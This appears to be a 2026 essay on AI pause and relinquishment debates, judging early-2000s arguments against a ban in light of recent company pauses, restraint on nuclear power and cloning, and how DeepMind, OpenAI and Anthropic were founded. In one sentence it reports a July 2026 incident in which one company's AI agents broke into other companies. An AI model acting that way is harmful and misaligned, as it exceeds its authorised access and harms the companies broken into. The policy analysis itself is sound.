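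Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is sincere. It moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said that delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But the company continued its other research, and postponing pretraining will probably change little. Lifland's model suggests that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects that estimate is slightly too low.

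The details of Amodei's legislation don't fit Sacks's charge well. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would normally want a single federal law that replaced state laws and shielded anyone who complied. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei opposed both, arguing that states should be free to go further in most areas and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. A waiting period only for models that advance the frontier would also burden the leading company most. On the other hand, the export controls he supports would hold back Chinese competitors, and a rich company can meet testing requirements more easily.

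The employees are more persuasive than their employers. Many would probably lose money if their companies slowed down, and those who endorsed Sanders's bill went well beyond what any chief executive had asked for. Amodei's alarm also seems genuine, but he has chosen a remedy his company can accept, and investors who bought its shares in November will make it harder to choose a stronger one.

### The pace of releases

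The calls for restraint did not slow the release of new models in the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the same day that it and OpenAI signed the Paris Call. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a few days later. Google, which had not signed, released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks.

The Straits Times reported that by the end of the month Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. This is a real change at one company, but it is only days old and is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. Releases are an imperfect measure of progress, because a company can stop selling new models and still use them to build better ones. In November the evaluators at METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

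## How the early dismissals look in hindsight

By the end of 2026, Yudkowsky had spent more than three years calling for a worldwide halt, and the head of a leading AI company wanted governments to have the power to block training runs. Neither fact proves that critics in the 2000s were wrong to reject relinquishment. They relied on six premises, and some of those that turned out to be false were good guesses at the time.

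| Premise | Reasonable between 2000 and 2008? | How it looks in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One defector is enough | Yes, as a precaution | Untested for superintelligence, false for the systems built so far |
| Computing power will spread to everyone | Yes | True for any fixed level of capability, false for the best models |
| Commercial value makes a technology unstoppable | No, because counterexamples already existed | False as a rule, though AI is a hard case |
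| Humanity has no "we" | Yes | Still true, but a halt could begin with a few governments |
| Advocacy would damage safety work | Plausible | Mostly false since 2023 |
| Favouring safe AI would work better | Plausible, though nobody compared the odds | It produced useful research and helped start a race |

### One defector is enough

Yudkowsky and Bostrom thought a ban on superintelligence would fail if a single group broke it. Their claim is untested because nobody has built a superintelligence. The best recent evidence for it is the July 2026 attack, in which one company's agents broke into other companies. A single violation mattered less with most older technologies. AI Impacts points out that someone worried about nuclear waste probably thinks two power plants are about twice as bad as one. If a single AI system can endanger the whole world, rules that work as well as those for nuclear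 power will not be enough.

So far, though, AI has improved over many releases, with several companies within months of each other, rather than in a chain reaction like the one Yudkowsky described in 2008. People had time to study the first serious accidents. If progress continues this way, a group that breaks a ban will gain a lead, but others will have a chance to respond.

A ban can also be worth having if someone eventually breaks it with fatal results. Grace suspects that people who think about AI risk tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited, and so count a temporary delay as no delay. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone breaks the ban and builds a superintelligence, the ban lasts ten years on average. Grace counts each extra year as eight billion person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that time would have to go into reducing the danger.

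### Computing power will spread to everyone

Computing power became much cheaper, as Yudkowsky had predicted. He noted that in March 2001 a chip performed about a billion operations a second, and that IBM was planning a machine for 2005 that would perform 10^15. By 2022 a single H100 could match the planned machine's speed, using less precise arithmetic, for about $34,000.

Yudkowsky did not foresee how much computing power the best AI would need. IBM's planned machine would have taken more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Even specialists missed this for a long time. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* includes a February 2016 message from Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, telling Elon Musk that AI needed powerful ideas from top people and that massive clusters of computers "play a less important role". If Sutskever believed this in 2016, it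 is hard to blame Yudkowsky for believing something similar fifteen years earlier.

Bostrom was closer to the truth in making an exception for technologies that need large manufacturing plants, though he did not apply it to AI. The early dismissals' premise may still come true, because better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips a given capability requires.

### Commercial value makes a technology unstoppable

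Bostrom wrote in 2002 that people probably could not stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential from being developed. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for exceptions, cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because it might harm others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases.

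| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | Since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | 1964 in the US, 1987 in Italy, 2011 in Germany |
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | 1974 |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | 1974 |

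Geoengineering here means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. In a challenge trial, doctors infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

American regulators stopped most new nuclear plants without banning them. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Only two American reactors begun after 1978 have been completed, both begun in 2013. The German government decided to close the country's nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. By one estimate, closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused 1,100 deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit, from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, was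 about $0.2 billion a year.

This restraint has lasted for decades in some places. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the country shut its last reactor by 1990, and 94% of voters rejected a revival in 2011. Elsewhere it has started to reverse. Belgium repealed its phase-out in May 2025, and in 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor that its owner planned to restart at Three Mile Island, partly because data centres need so much power. France never held back and gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear plants. Italy's ban worked for Italy despite this, but an Italian ban on superintelligence would not protect Italians from a superintelligence built in France.

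Human cloning is a purer case of restraint. Scientists announced the first cloned sheep in 1997, and in 2001 Yudkowsky conceded that a backlash might keep human cloning rare, secretive and expensive. The restraint went further than that, since nobody has shown that a cloned child exists, even though Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018. Many countries have banned human cloning separately, without a binding global treaty. However, AI Impacts has not investigated cloning. Cloning is also weak evidence about restraint on commercially valuable technology, because few people want a clone and most attempts in animals fail. It is better evidence that countries can converge on a norm.

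#### What these cases can and cannot prove

AI Impacts looked for cases where people held back. A few such cases are enough to refute the rule that people always build valuable technologies, but estimating how often restraint succeeds would require a list of all the tempting technologies, including those that people pursued. Secrecy can also make restraint look more common than it is. In 1980 a researcher might have listed biological weapons as a temptation the Soviet Union had resisted, when it was secretly developing them. Other cases of restraint go uncounted because people seldom notice a valuable technology that nobody pursued. Grace observes that outsiders struggle to tell a hopeless line of research from one that scientists avoid out of embarrassment.

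*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises the lessons of the three cases. Korzekwa's biggest doubt about applying them to AI concerns who would have gained from the technology. Society loses when a country burns coal instead of uranium, but no electricity company can charge for the lives that cleaner air would have saved. AI companies can charge their customers, so they have a stronger reason to go ahead. Inspectors can also recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, which is much harder with a forbidden training run.

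Two other differences make AI easier to resist. The harm in AI Impacts' cases falls mainly on other people, but someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone has a selfish reason not to build it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* also argues that regulators find it much easier to prevent an innovation than to stop an existing one from spreading. That favours banning superintelligence, which does not exist yet, over trying to recall models that people have already downloaded.

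Korzekwa also explains why restraint can persist even when it means giving up large benefits. The public blames regulators who approve something harmful but hardly notices when they block something good. An AI regulator would probably face the same incentive, which would make a pause less likely to collapse but harder to end.

Of the six premises, this one was the least excusable at the time. American and Italian restraint on nuclear power was already well known in 2002, and Brown and Duguid had cited the American case in arguing against Joy. Bostrom might have replied that a ban on a dangerous technology has to hold without exception, but that reply relies on the premise about defectors.

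### Humanity has no "we"

Yudkowsky published his objection to Joy's "we" on 15 June 2001. About six weeks later, after years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. Joy had wanted to build on that convention, so the rejection supported Yudkowsky's objection.

Yudkowsky is still right that humanity has no standing ability to decide things together. The United States and China have a hotline for AI incidents but no agreement to limit training. But he overestimated how large a "we" the first steps would need. Four governments could cut off nearly all new AI chips, and about ten companies train the most capable models. Bostrom was more careful, writing in 2002 that how far "we" can affect the pace of a technology depends on how we define the word.

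Countries also sometimes adopt similar restraints without coordinating. Grace notes that countries with quite different cultures have converged on similar caution about many risky technologies, and takes this as evidence that ethical thought and social influence cross borders easily. A country that abandons the common rules does not always gain an advantage. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines before Western countries did, but AI Impacts judges that those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West. A country that broke with others' restraint on AI would likewise need talent and chips as well as a willingness to take risks.

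### Advocacy would damage safety work

Yudkowsky expected that if campaigners won, Congress would pass useless rules such as "nonoverridable Asimov Laws", after the science fiction writer's laws for robots. He doubted that anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and that a court could check. He was probably right about the guarantee. But the laws governments have since passed do not try to dictate an AI's motives. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require large developers to assess risks and report serious incidents.

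Grace adds that a law meant only to slow AI down does not have to be cleverly designed. She compares slowing AI to disabling a car, which people can do without knowing how to build one. Clumsy rules have slowed many industries by accident. Her argument answers Yudkowsky's objection if safety researchers need time, but not if the rules slow safety research as much as everything else.

He also feared that hostility towards AI would hurt the people trying to make it safe. There has been little sign of this since 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement on extinction two months after the pause letter, governments set up institutes to test models, and company employees have since endorsed demands much stronger than the letter's. But by 2023 safety researchers had money, jobs and friends in the companies. In 2001 the field consisted of a few people, and a public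 panic might have discredited it before it got going, though nobody can test that now.

Others who shared Yudkowsky's fears were less worried about publicity. In 2002, Bostrom recommended raising public awareness of existential risks. He argued that without some public support, democracies would struggle to act before a visible disaster, and that waiting for a disaster was not an option. Safety researchers mostly ignored this good advice for twenty years.

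### Favouring safe AI would work better

Instead of a ban, Yudkowsky proposed supporting the kind of AI he preferred and trying to speed it up. He rightly noted that this approach did some good from the first supporter onwards, whereas a ban achieved nothing until a campaign had enough political power. But the people and money the cause attracted went into building AI as well as making it safe.

#### DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

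Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference with funding from the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind. In *The end is nigh*, Alton also credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

This early money may have been hard to replace. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, Thiel was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because hardly anyone else believed in the idea. By late 2012 he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, and he didn't want to invest more. DeepMind ran into money trouble, and its founders sold it to Google in 2014.

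That sale helped lead to the creation of a competitor, OpenAI. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer, and in February 2015 Sam Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. Three months later, Altman emailed Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so he thought someone other than Google should do it first. Altman had reached the same conclusion as the early critics and used it as a reason to start OpenAI.

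In the same email, Altman promised that the project would support all regulation, and in June he told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". But he wanted to postpone a public letter about regulation until the laboratory was under way. When OpenAI launched in December, it was already in a bidding war for staff. Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make them large counteroffers, and he proposed raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year.

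Musk was motivated by fear of a particular rival. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes colleagues who recalled his concern that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". OpenAI started as a nonprofit, but now says it later realised it would have to change its structure to attract enough capital.

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic the following year, partly over disagreements about how seriously OpenAI took safety. Jaan Tallinn, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round and had also invested in DeepMind. Two years later, the institute published the letter asking all these companies to pause.

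In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in Smoking Robot, 2023). Altman was answering a critic and may have exaggerated. But the private emails from 2015 support the broader point that OpenAI's founders acted on fears about AI that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had done much to spread.

#### Weighing the race against the research

People worried about AI risk did not invent modern AI. The Toronto researchers who won the 2012 image contest were not among them, and Google started its own deep learning group in 2011 and published the transformer in 2017. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, other companies would probably have built similar models, though perhaps years later. But Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that an extra competitor usually makes a race more dangerous, especially when teams fear a rival's victory, as Musk feared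 DeepMind's.

The same strategy also funded most existing safety research. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly showed how to train an AI from people's judgements of its behaviour. Anthropic and others have studied what happens inside models, and companies now test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. A race between companies less concerned about the danger might have produced little of this work. The heads of the three companies signed the extinction statement, but no leader at Meta did.

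Safety research and capabilities progress have been hard to separate. Training models on people's judgements made them more helpful and less offensive, which was a large part of why millions of people wanted ChatGPT. Its release then set off the race that safety researchers had hoped to avoid.

The strategy has so far failed by Yudkowsky's original standard. It was supposed to produce a method for building safe superintelligence before anyone could build a dangerous one, and nobody has such a method. It has not been worthless, though, because today's company leaders understand the danger better than their predecessors would have, and some have asked for limits.

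### What a campaign in 2000 could have achieved

A campaign to ban dangerous AI in 2000 would have had little to ban. Neural networks were out of fashion, and nobody knew which line of research would lead to powerful AI. There was no product to alarm the public. Governments also had less control over chips than they do now. Around two dozen companies had advanced chip factories in 2000, while only three make leading-edge processors today. The campaign would probably have failed or led to a law against the wrong technology.

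Campaigners for early institutions would have had better prospects. Korzekwa finds that scientists, even single individuals, have the most influence over a technology when it is young. Geoengineering research was taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke with the norm in 2006, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. The example shows that a small field's norms can be very effective but that one respected person can easily end them.

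AI already had something like this taboo. Altman recalled that when DeepMind was raising money, AGI was far outside what respectable people would discuss. The taboo had nothing to do with safety, but it kept money and talent away. Yudkowsky's circle helped to end it by holding conferences and introducing researchers to investors. If its members had wanted to slow AI down in 2005, they could have started without a treaty by not doing these things.

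AI researchers could also have prepared for the time when AI might become dangerous. In the 1940s, Leo Szilard and other physicists kept nuclear findings from Germany. They sent papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but asked the editors to delay publication. AI researchers could have adopted a similar system, agreed on what would count as a warning sign, or asked governments to keep track of large computers. None of this required knowing when AI would become dangerous, and it would have taken few resources. In 2002, Bostrom complained that scholars had written more about the life of the dung fly than about existential risks.

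It is doubtful that such institutions would have survived twenty years without a visible threat. Companies would have resented them, and officials might have closed them during one of AI's disappointing periods. But the early critics hardly discussed creating them, because they treated a permanent worldwide ban as the only alternative to doing nothing.

### What the authors have said since

Bill Joy later moved towards defence, the remedy he had rejected in 2000. He joined the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005, and the firm soon raised $200 million to invest in protection against pandemics. At the TED conference in 2006, he said that people cannot pick the future but can steer it.

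Ray Kurzweil's position has changed least. In 2023 he declined to sign the pause letter, giving much the same arguments he had made to Joy. He called the letter's threshold too vague to be practical and warned that those who paused might fall far behind those who did not. He thought a more tailored approach could address the signatories' concerns without holding back medicine and other useful fields.

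In 2002, Bostrom thought a ban would probably fail. By 2023, he had nearly the opposite worry. He told the website UnHerd that growing public fear might stop AI for good, and that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. His 2026 paper treats the date of superintelligence as something people can choose, and often recommends a short pause just before the end of development.

Yudkowsky held his early view for more than twenty years. In April 2022 he wrote, in a passage Grace quotes, that the danger "isn't primarily a social-political problem" of getting people to listen. He has also blamed Musk for founding OpenAI, which he thinks destroyed a new spirit of cooperation among AI researchers. Less than a year after the 2022 post, he was asking governments to shut down the large computer clusters.
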